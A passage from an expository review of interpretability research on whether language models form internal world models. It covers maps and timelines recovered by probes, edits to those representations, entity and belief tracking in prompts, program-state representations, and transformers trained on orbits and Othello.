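Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors have an unfair advantage. They come with the right person or place already identified, whereas Llama-2 has to infer which one a name refers to, and the lists come largely from Wikipedia. Still, the vectors show that fixed associations are enough for an $R^2$ of about 0.8. The associations needn't be about geography. Names of eastern places are close to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places to words such as "UCLA" and "Purdue". Llama-2's much smaller median error for places is harder to explain this way, though richer associations might account for some of it.

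Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the maps mathematically. They start with a table that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$M_{ij}\approx\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

$P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. For places and dates, the table entry $M_{ij}$ depends mostly on the distance between the two. Methods like Word2Vec learn the table's largest eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that keep their proportions when multiplied by the table.

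Take four towns along a road, and suppose the score is 1 for a town with itself, 1/2 for neighbours, 1/4 for towns two stops apart and 1/8 for the two ends. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14&\tfrac18\\ \tfrac12&1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac18&\tfrac14&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-1\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-1\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first eigenvector of this table reflects only what all four towns have in common. The second, shown here, lists the towns in order along the road, although the middle gap is too wide. Nobody supplied the towns' positions, but a linear probe could read their order from this one component of the word vectors.

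With many places or dates, the eigenvectors are waves. The slowest waves are the strongest, and each faster one adds detail, so a linear probe can estimate a coordinate well by combining a few of them. Karkada and colleagues found roughly the predicted patterns for US states in word vectors and in the activations of a large language model.

The months still formed their usual circle after every co-occurrence between two months was deleted from the counts for English Wikipedia, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. The time of year is a hidden variable that affects so much of the vocabulary that the direct evidence from pairs of months is hardly needed.

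This partly answers the objection. If the real layout of the world shapes the word counts, then a network that compresses the counts recovers something about the layout, and "it's only co-occurrence" is no longer an alternative to "it has a map". This doesn't show that the network uses the map. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding can't settle whether language models have world models, and his argument doesn't cover evidence from interventions.

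### Edits to locations and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. The activity of one such neuron in Llama-2 7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that said a work "was written in 19" and held this neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. A neuron that simply favoured certain digits after "19" would have the same effect. Switching off a neuron related to location most harmed predictions about climate, and switching off another made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". A coarse map of regions could explain both effects.

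In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, complete sentences about which country a city is in. As it did so, they used the gradients of a location probe to edit the cities' coordinates in the model's middle layer. Edits that made the decoded location more accurate raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits that made the location less accurate lowered the model's accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

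Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already using its geographical information about as well as it could, so there was little to gain. But the collapse may be ordinary damage to the model, because an edit that keeps increasing a probe's error has no natural stopping point. In another test, they changed Tokyo's encoded coordinates to those of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from the last layer. The classifier's scores rose for South American countries and fell for Asian ones, but its top answer didn't change. After the Othello edits, by contrast, the model predicted almost exactly the legal moves for the edited board. The evidence that language models use coordinates to identify countries is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board.

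### Larger models and unequal maps

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested many more models on the worldwide list. Even very small models contained a rough map, and accuracy rose steadily with size in every family. Larger models also have more numbers in each activation for a probe to use. To test whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues padded the activations of smaller models with duplicate values. This made the probes slightly worse, so the extra numbers alone don't account for it.

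The maps are least accurate in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were less equally distributed, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. For example, if the error falls from 10 to 4 in one country and from 20 to 12 in another, both maps improve, but the second country's error rises from twice the first's to three times.

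Errors were somewhat smaller in countries named more often in the training text, while the population of a place made no difference. One would expect this if the maps come from text statistics. It also means the average score can be good even when the map is poor for much of the world.

### Layouts described in a prompt

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models represent the objects in a described scene in a three-dimensional space, at positions that match the description. Moving an object's position within this space changed the model's answers about where the object was. For the relation "above", the edit worked in all 100 test cases. Word counts from the training data can't explain how a model represents an arrangement of objects that first appears in its prompt.

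*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports weaker results. On tasks that required reasoning about spatial relations or following spatial instructions, linear probes reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Copying middle-layer activations from a run with a different layout shifted the answers towards that layout, so the models used some of this information. But the encoding was fragile and differed between tasks. The two results are compatible if models can reliably represent a simple relation such as "above" but have trouble keeping a whole layout up to date over several steps.

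### The order of events

The timeline that a probe recovers from Llama-2 puts Cleopatra's death before Dante's, but it is nearly useless for ordering the deaths of historical figures who were contemporaries. In Barenholtz's test of the 7B model, the correlation between predicted and true years of death was only 0.12 within a century and 0.02 within a decade.

Recent news is easier to date. If the headlines in Gurnee and Tegmark's list are spread evenly over 2010 to 2020, the 70B model's $R^2$ of 0.746 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 years, which is small enough to order most pairs of headlines that are several years apart.

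Models may also place years relative to the present. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that early layers represent years like other numbers, on a roughly logarithmic scale, while deeper layers represent each year's distance from a reference year. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models gave their best answers for the present, and that their answers got worse faster towards the future than towards the past. Neither result shows that a model can put two events in the right order.

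### Facts that hold only in certain years

Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. To complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", a model has to use the year to choose between the two clubs.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that matter for facts that change over time but not for facts that don't, and called them temporal heads. They switched off one or two of these heads in each of three models and measured the average probability of the correct answer.

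| Model | Dated facts: before → after | Unchanging facts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Without the attention heads, the models more often gave an answer from the wrong year, such as the name of an earlier president. The heads also responded when the prompt described a year without its number, for example as the year of the Athens Olympics. Removing the heads specifically affected dated facts, but the correct answers kept most of their probability, so other parts of the models must contribute too.

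In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how four models use a year in the prompt to recall a fact about a person. The models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters and include Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers blocked attention to the year from different positions in the prompt and found two routes by which the year affects the answer. In the earlier layers, the year changes the activation on the person's name. From the middle layers onwards, the last token of the prompt also attends to the year directly. The models use both routes for most questions.

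To test the first route, the researchers copied the activation on the name from a 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt. This raised the score of the 2010 answer and lowered that of the 2020 answer, while the scores for other years hardly changed. They then tried adding an average "2010" shift calculated from other people's names, which recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. If the models stored a career as positions along one shared timeline, the average shift should have worked much better. The models seem instead to combine the year with what they have learned about each person.

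These results cover only questions about 2010 to 2020 that the models already answered correctly. Outside researchers can't make such edits in the leading closed models of 2026, so it's unclear whether those models work the same way.

### Where a model places the present

A model's training text ends at some date, but nothing in the training task requires the model to represent that date as "now". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used two methods to measure which year a model represents as the present. One compares verb tenses. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after "In 2040 there" it should predict "will". The model's implied present is the year at which the present and future forms become more likely than the past forms. Across 13 models trained only to predict text, this year was on average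 within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

Simple counts of training text can nearly reproduce where a language model places the present. In the second stage of OLMo2 7B's training data, counting which tense follows "In [year] there" places the present in 2024, the same year as the model does. But the model also uses an internal representation of the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in its activations at the year, and when they copied the value along this direction from a prompt with a different year, the predicted tense changed to match that year.

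The second way is to ask the model what year it is. Before instruction training, the OLMo2 models gave inconsistent answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016. Afterwards they consistently answered 2023, which was close to the year implied by their verb tenses.

The model's direct answer and its implied present no longer agreed when the researchers tried to change the year. Stating a new date in the prompt produced the intended direct answer for 94.6% of 351 target years, but it moved the implied present to the target in only 1.7% of cases. Editing the weights could change either one but not both. A model told that it is 2031 may therefore answer "2031" when asked for the year and still continue "In 2028 there" with "will".

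## Tracked situations: entities in stories and variables in programs

Situation tracking means following a state that a text sets up and changes, such as the location of a key in a story, the contents of a box, or the value of a variable in a program. Because this state depends on the text, a language model has to compute it from the prompt and hold it in its activations, whereas it can store a fixed fact, such as the location of Rome, in its weights during training.

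The table shows a four-sentence example next to Python code that does the same thing.

| Text | Code | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in Box 1. | `box1 = {"key"}` | key | not yet described |
| The ring is in Box 2. | `box2 = {"ring"}` | key | ring |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. | `box1.remove("key"); box2.add("key")` | empty | key, ring |
| Remove the ring from Box 2. | `box2.remove("ring")` | empty | key |

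No sentence states that Box 1 ends up empty or that Box 2 contains only the key. A reader could work this out by updating both boxes after every sentence, as the code does. Or the reader could wait for a question about Box 2 and then look back for the sentences that affect it. Both methods give the right answer here, so you can't tell from the answer alone which one a model uses.

### Beakers and text adventures

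In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested two language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts are instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms and handles objects in a text adventure. They fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, then trained linear probes to read the current state from the activations.

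In Alchemy, the probe used only the activations on the words that first described a beaker, such as "the second beaker has 2 red". BART and T5 have an encoder that reads text in both directions, so later instructions can change the activations on earlier words. (In GPT-style models they can't.)

The probe on T5 was right about 75.5% of beakers, compared with 64.9% for a probe on an untrained network and 62.7% for always answering that nothing had changed. The T5 probe got every beaker right in only 14.3% of cases. In TextWorld, it was right about 96.9% of objects, compared with 74.5% for the untrained network, and 53.8% of complete states, compared with 11.3%.

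To test whether the models used this information, the researchers wrote pairs of texts that started with the same beakers. One text ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. In the first text's activations, they replaced the part for the second beaker's description with the matching part from the second text. The result should represent two empty beakers, a situation that neither text describes. Of the instructions T5 then generated, 75.4% were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited activations of the two texts. Millière and Buckner call this tentative evidence that the model represents the state approximately.

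*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) found that most of the probe's success in Alchemy came from easy cases. For 87.6% of the beakers, the beaker ended up either with its original contents or empty, and a single instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to determine that a beaker is empty. The probe was right about 86.8% of these beakers and 3.1% of the others. The edit involved only emptied beakers, so although it suggests that T5 uses some record of which beakers are empty, it doesn't show that T5 can combine several changes to the same beaker.

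### Boxes, code and short stories

Kim and Schuster turned the box example into a longer, harder test. The prompt describes seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right contents. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. The strongest GPT-3.5 model consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned with the box.

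The GPT-3.5 models had been trained on a mix of text and code, and GPT-3 mainly on text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether code made the difference by comparing open models with versions trained further on code. The extra code training clearly helped DeepSeek and the larger Llama 2 models, but only slightly helped the smallest Llama 2 model and Gemma. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction training, correctly gave the contents of 64.9% of the boxes that at least one operation had affected. A plausible explanation is that the next line of a program often depends on a variable's current value, so tracking helps a model predict code more than it helps it predict prose.

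Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the box format made the ability look rarer than it is. They wrote short, readable stories in which characters carry objects between places, and asked where one object ended up. People answered 75.3% of open questions correctly, and 79.3% when they could choose between answers. A model was counted as choosing correctly if it gave the correct ending a higher probability than an incorrect one. Model accuracy rose from 53.5% for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 89.6% for one with 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Replacing the objects' names with invented words made little difference, so the models weren't relying on where such objects usually are.

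Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect even with four objects and four locations. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers.

The story test also requires less tracking than the box test. An object's location depends only on its last move, whereas a box's contents depend on every operation that affected it. Small models without specialised code training can evidently track object locations, but the results don't rule out that code training helps with tracking box contents.

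### Labels that keep pairs apart

A prompt may contain several people and several places, so a model has to represent which belongs with which. Suppose that, according to the prompt, Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai capital. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, a model has to connect him with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models do this with matching labels, which they call binding IDs:

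1. The model assigns one label to the first pair and another to the second, regardless of which names and countries they contain.
2. It adds the label to the activation on the person and a matching label to the activation on the country.
3. When a question names Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches his.

For person $e$ and country $a$ in pair number $k$, the activations are approximately

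$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where $f$ encodes the person or country and $b$ is the label. Because the two parts are simply added, researchers can change the label and leave the rest alone. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country labels, $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$, by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the activation on "France" and subtracting it from the one on "Thailand" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still answered according to the original text.

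| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the original pairs, and the model's accuracy recovers. If the edits had only damaged the activations, two edits should have lowered accuracy more than one.

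The labels also work across tasks. With three people and three countries, labels measured on a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for labels measured on the capitals task and 31% for random vectors. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism.

### How a model fetches the answer

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced how CodeLlama 13B uses such information to find what is in a box. Their account builds on a circuit that Prakash and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a prompt includes "The ring is in Box 2" and ends with "Box 2 contains the":

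1. At "Box 2" in the description, attention heads in early layers collect the ring's position in the list of objects.
2. At "Box 2" in the question, heads in middle layers attend to the earlier "Box 2" and copy the position.
3. At the final "the", other middle-layer heads copy the position from the question's "Box 2".
4. Heads in later layers use the position to attend to "ring" and raise its probability.

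Many heads share the last step. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists 40 of them in LLaMA 7B.

The middle layers pass on the object's position, not its name. Tang and colleagues showed this by copying activations from a second prompt that had different objects in a different order. The model then answered with the object at the copied position in the original prompt.

Models can reliably use position to retrieve an object only near the beginning and end of a long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that the position signal blurs in the middle, and that models supplement it by retrieving the object through the word paired with it or through a pointer to the object itself. All nine models in the study, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, combined these mechanisms.

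### What characters believe

A story can contain more than one version of the same situation. If Ben moves Ana's key while she is out of the room, the model has to distinguish where the key is from where Ana thinks it is. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does.

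They found that the model stores labels for the character, the object and its new state together, at the word that names the state. When asked what a character believes, the model first finds the matching state label and then uses it to retrieve the word itself. If the story states that one character can see the other, the model creates an additional label for that relation, which it uses to retrieve what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs. Tracking beliefs in these stories therefore uses much the same mechanism as tracking the contents of boxes, with one more item in each group of labels.

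Binding also makes it possible to read whole statements from the activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", ordinary probes could detect two names and two jobs without revealing who has which job. In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced propositional probes, which identify the names and jobs, then pair them using a subspace of the activations in which words that belong together are similar. The probes output a list of statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which could be useful for monitoring models. The researchers built the probes from simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

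### Waiting for the question

None of this shows whether a model keeps the contents of every box up to date as it reads. Tang and colleagues tested this with two kinds of linear probe on the last word of the prompt. The first kind predicted which box each object was in, and the second predicted only whether an object was in the box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the prompt, the first kind was right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). The second kind was right nearly 90% of the time (chance is about 50%).

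CodeLlama thus seems to work out a box's contents only when a question makes them relevant. It appears to gather all the relevant sentences at once, and the researchers found no sign that it applies the operations one by one in successive layers.

This differs from Othello-GPT, whose activations represent the whole board after every move. One likely reason is that almost any part of an Othello board can affect which moves are legal next, while the contents of Box 5 rarely affect the next word unless the text is about Box 5.

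Gathering everything at once makes removals difficult. When CodeLlama reads "Remove the ring from Box 2", it attaches a "removed" tag to the word "ring", and the tag later makes "ring" less likely as an answer. Probes also found a tag at the box number, but erasing it had no effect on the removed object. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the ring as gone from every box. This causes no errors in Kim and Schuster's test, because every object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted which cases would cause errors and wrote tests for them. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

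| Test | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains | 84% | 49% |
| Same object in two boxes | Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains | 56% | 27% |
| Object put back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains | 62% | 1% |

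The test with two pills is the fairest, because an instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might make a human reader suspect a mistake too. Erasing the tag brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of failures in the first two tests, so the tag seems to be the main cause there. Erasing it helped less with objects that someone had put back, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

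The "removed" tag is a heuristic that works only if each object is unique. It also shows how a model can pass a tracking test without representing the state the test was meant to measure.

### Longer chains of updates

Accuracy on the box test falls as a box goes through more changes. The strongest GPT-3.5 model got slightly more than 25% of boxes right after seven changes. A tracker that handled each change correctly 82% of the time would do about as well, since $0.82^7\approx 0.25$. The decline therefore doesn't require a sudden breakdown at some number of changes.

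Accuracy fell faster when an operation didn't name the objects, as in "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2". With several such changes, GPT-3.5 did little better than the guessing baseline. We would expect this from a model that gathers named objects at the end, because the sentence names no objects and the model would first have to work out what was in Box 1. This explanation is a guess, since Tang and colleagues didn't study GPT-3.5.

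Training on the task helps, but the gains only partly carry over to longer prompts. When Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5 on prompts with at most two operations, the model got more than 45% of boxes right on longer prompts. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) made the test harder by increasing the number of operations from 12 to 32 and filling only half the boxes, so that each object moves more often. The paper argues that such long chains are difficult for standard transformers, which fits the earlier point about their fixed number of layers.

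Tang and colleagues suggest another cause. The tags at the box numbers would be better to use, but they become harder to read as the number of operations grows. This may partly explain why models do better when they write out intermediate steps, since each step then covers only a short stretch of text.

### A robot with hidden intermediate steps

Programs are a good test of tracking because running a program gives the exact state after every instruction. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The paper's version has an 8×8 grid with obstacles, no loops or conditions, and five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`.

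Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token on 500,000 examples. Each example shows five grids before and after a program runs, followed by the program itself, which has 6 to 10 instructions. The examples never show a grid partway through a program.

To test the network, the researchers gave it new pairs of grids and had it write a program. After each instruction, they ran the unfinished program to find the robot's true state. They trained probes to predict three facts about that state from the network's activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The table gives the combined accuracy (the geometric mean of the three accuracies) at the end of training.

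| Probe | Current state | One instruction later | Two instructions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| True current state as the guess | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The "later" columns concern instructions the network had not yet written. Only the largest probe, when predicting two instructions ahead, did better than a baseline that assumes nothing will change. That baseline is hard to beat because it is given the true current state, which the probe has to infer. Some ability to look ahead is unsurprising, since the prompt contains the final grids the program has to produce.

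Training went through three phases, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. During babbling, the first half of training, the programs were repetitive and about 10% were correct. At one point the network wrote nine `pickMarker` instructions whatever the grids showed. During syntax acquisition, between 50% and 75% of the way through, the programs became far more varied, but the share of correct ones reached only 25%. During semantics acquisition, the last quarter, the variety hardly changed, while the share of correct programs rose to 92.4%.

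Probe accuracy rose together with the share of correct programs during the last phase. That is only modest evidence of a connection, because many things improve during training. Stronger evidence against simple recall is that the training programs all had at least six instructions, so the network had no complete examples of shorter programs to memorize.

### Changing what the instructions mean

The probes with hidden layers did much better than the linear one, but they may have been computing the state themselves. The activations might hold only the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probes might have learned to run the program.

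Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions new meanings. Suppose `move` now means "turn right" and `turnRight` means "move forward", and take a robot that starts out facing north:

| Program so far | Original meaning | Swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | one step north, facing north | at the start, facing east |
| `move, turnRight` | one step north, facing east | one step east, facing east |
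| `move, turnRight, move` | one step north and one east, facing east | one step east, facing south |

They trained new probes on the same activations to predict the program's states under changed meanings of its commands. If the activations only recorded the program's text, probes should learn either set of meanings about equally well. The probes did worse with the changed meanings, which suggests that the network had already partly interpreted the program according to the original ones.

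Exchanging the meanings of `turnLeft` and `turnRight`, for example, would be a poor test. The robot's new path would mirror the old one except where obstacles got in the way, so a probe could easily derive the new state from the old one.

The original meanings may still have an advantage, because the prompt shows where the robot ends up under them but not under the changed ones. This could explain part of the gap. The control also changes only the probe's labels, not the network, so it can't show whether the network uses the intermediate states to choose its next instruction.

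In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) described the process that generates the training text as an explicit causal model, with the intermediate states as hidden variables. They again concluded that the network learns to represent these variables.

### Programs with the steps written out

Developers can also put the intermediate states into the training text. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), an early example, added the true contents of the beakers to the Alchemy texts, which improved the model's predictions of both the state and the text. The added information should have helped less if the original model had already represented and used the state well.

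Meta did this on a large scale for programs. Its Code World Model, which *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes, has 32 billion parameters. Its training included many records of Python programs as they ran, along with records of software agents at work. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains the format for program runs. Each executed line is an action, and the values of the variables after it are the state. For example, if a function receives `x = 3` and then executes `y = x + 1`, the record goes from

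`{"x": 3}` to `{"x": .., "y": 4}`

where the two dots mean that `x` hasn't changed. The model learns to predict the next line to run and the state that results.

This is close to a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the recorded state would not count as emergent, because it appears in the model's output. The Karel network is more informative about what prediction alone produces, because its training text left those states out.

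Written states make each update simpler, because the model has to work out the effect of only one line at a time, but it still has to retrieve earlier values. When a later line uses `x`, the most recent entries may contain only dots, so the model has to look back to the line where `x` last received a value, which could be thousands of tokens earlier in a long run.

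## Physical laws in models of orbits and video

Unlike the state of a program, the position of a planet or a falling ball changes continuously. A network could predict a planet's position by extending the curve it has traced so far, or by computing the force on it and the motion that results. Both methods work for ordinary orbits, so accurate predictions don't show whether a network has learned the law of gravity.

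### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. With enough observations of an orbit, anyone can fit the ellipse and continue along it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ of two bodies and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

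Here $G$ is a constant. For a planet at position $\vec r_t$ and a much heavier star of mass $M$ at the origin, the position after a short time $\Delta t$ is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's latest movement in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. Newton's method therefore needs only the last two positions and the star's mass. Changing $M$ also shows that a planet on a circular orbit would escape if the star suddenly lost half its mass, which neither the old ellipse nor an orrery can show.

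### Testing how a network learns

The inductive bias probe, which Keyon Vafa and three co-authors introduced in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, checks whether a network learns new tasks in terms of the state. For a world with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
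3. Record the copy's answers on other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the answer for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state that $x$ leads to. The first score, R-IB, measures whether the network respects the state, and the second, D-IB, whether it distinguishes states:

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\;\big|\;\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

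$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\;\big|\;\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Take the switch that starts in the off position. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain only "flip, wait", which leaves it on, and "flip, flip", which leaves it off. A network that looks only at the last token would learn to give the "on" label to anything ending in "wait" and the "off" label to anything ending in "flip". Its answers on four other histories would be:

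| Labels for on / off | flip (on) | flip, wait, wait (on) | wait (off) | wait, flip, flip (off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Histories in the same state get the same answer in 4 of 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.5. Histories in different states get different answers in 4 of 16, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that tracked the switch would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because two random labels are the same half the time. The paper therefore rescales both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that gives the same answer to everything has a perfect R-IB.

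Orbits have infinitely many states, so the team replaced the labels with weighted sums of the state variables (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They then tested whether the network and an oracle that received the true state gave similar answers for the same pairs of orbits.

### Accurate orbits, false laws of gravity

The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the coordinates of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the tiny gravitational pull between planets.

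The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth that of a baseline that repeated the last known position. But it did badly on the inductive bias probe. After fine-tuning, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

Next, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor, even though the true force always points at the star, whose position is in the input. A simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled cases predicted the forces well.

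In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems. The team took five random samples of solar systems and ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for each sample.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\Big/\left(\frac1r+m_2\right)$ |
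| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

With the true state as input, the simple method's predictions led to the correct law, $m_1m_2/r^2$, for all five samples.

These formulas probably don't describe anything the network computes, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law. The results are better evidence that the network has no single law of gravity than that it learned five false laws.

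The experiments largely avoid the possible objection that positions don't reveal a planet's mass. Gravity pulls twice as hard on a planet twice as heavy, but the planet follows the same orbit because its acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass. In the test on our solar system, the team rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the masses. In the larger test, the fine-tuning data included two true forces from every test orbit, so in principle the network only had to learn how force changes with distance.

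The team also tried three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models the planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the remaining values were poor.

### Othello boards and sets of legal moves

The same paper applies the probe to networks trained on Othello games. A transformer trained on games scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on games therefore didn't make the network more likely to give the same board the same answer, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

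The team suspected that the trained networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and separating them does little to help a network that only predicts moves. The transformer's D-IB score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The four other designs they tested showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned networks of another design, Mamba, to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

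A network can represent the board and still have a low D-IB score, so this result does not necessarily contradict the linear probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly from Othello-GPT. The inductive bias probe gives two boards unrelated labels even if they differ by only one disc. A network that stores each square separately would tend to give such boards similar answers, which lowers its score.

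Results on more natural tasks support this reading. The team fine-tuned transformers to say whether a board had more black or white discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So the networks group boards by legal moves to some extent, but what they learn about the board still helps with new tasks.

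### Retraining the orbit models

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure on orbits to how the network received the coordinates. The orbit study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token embeddings with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

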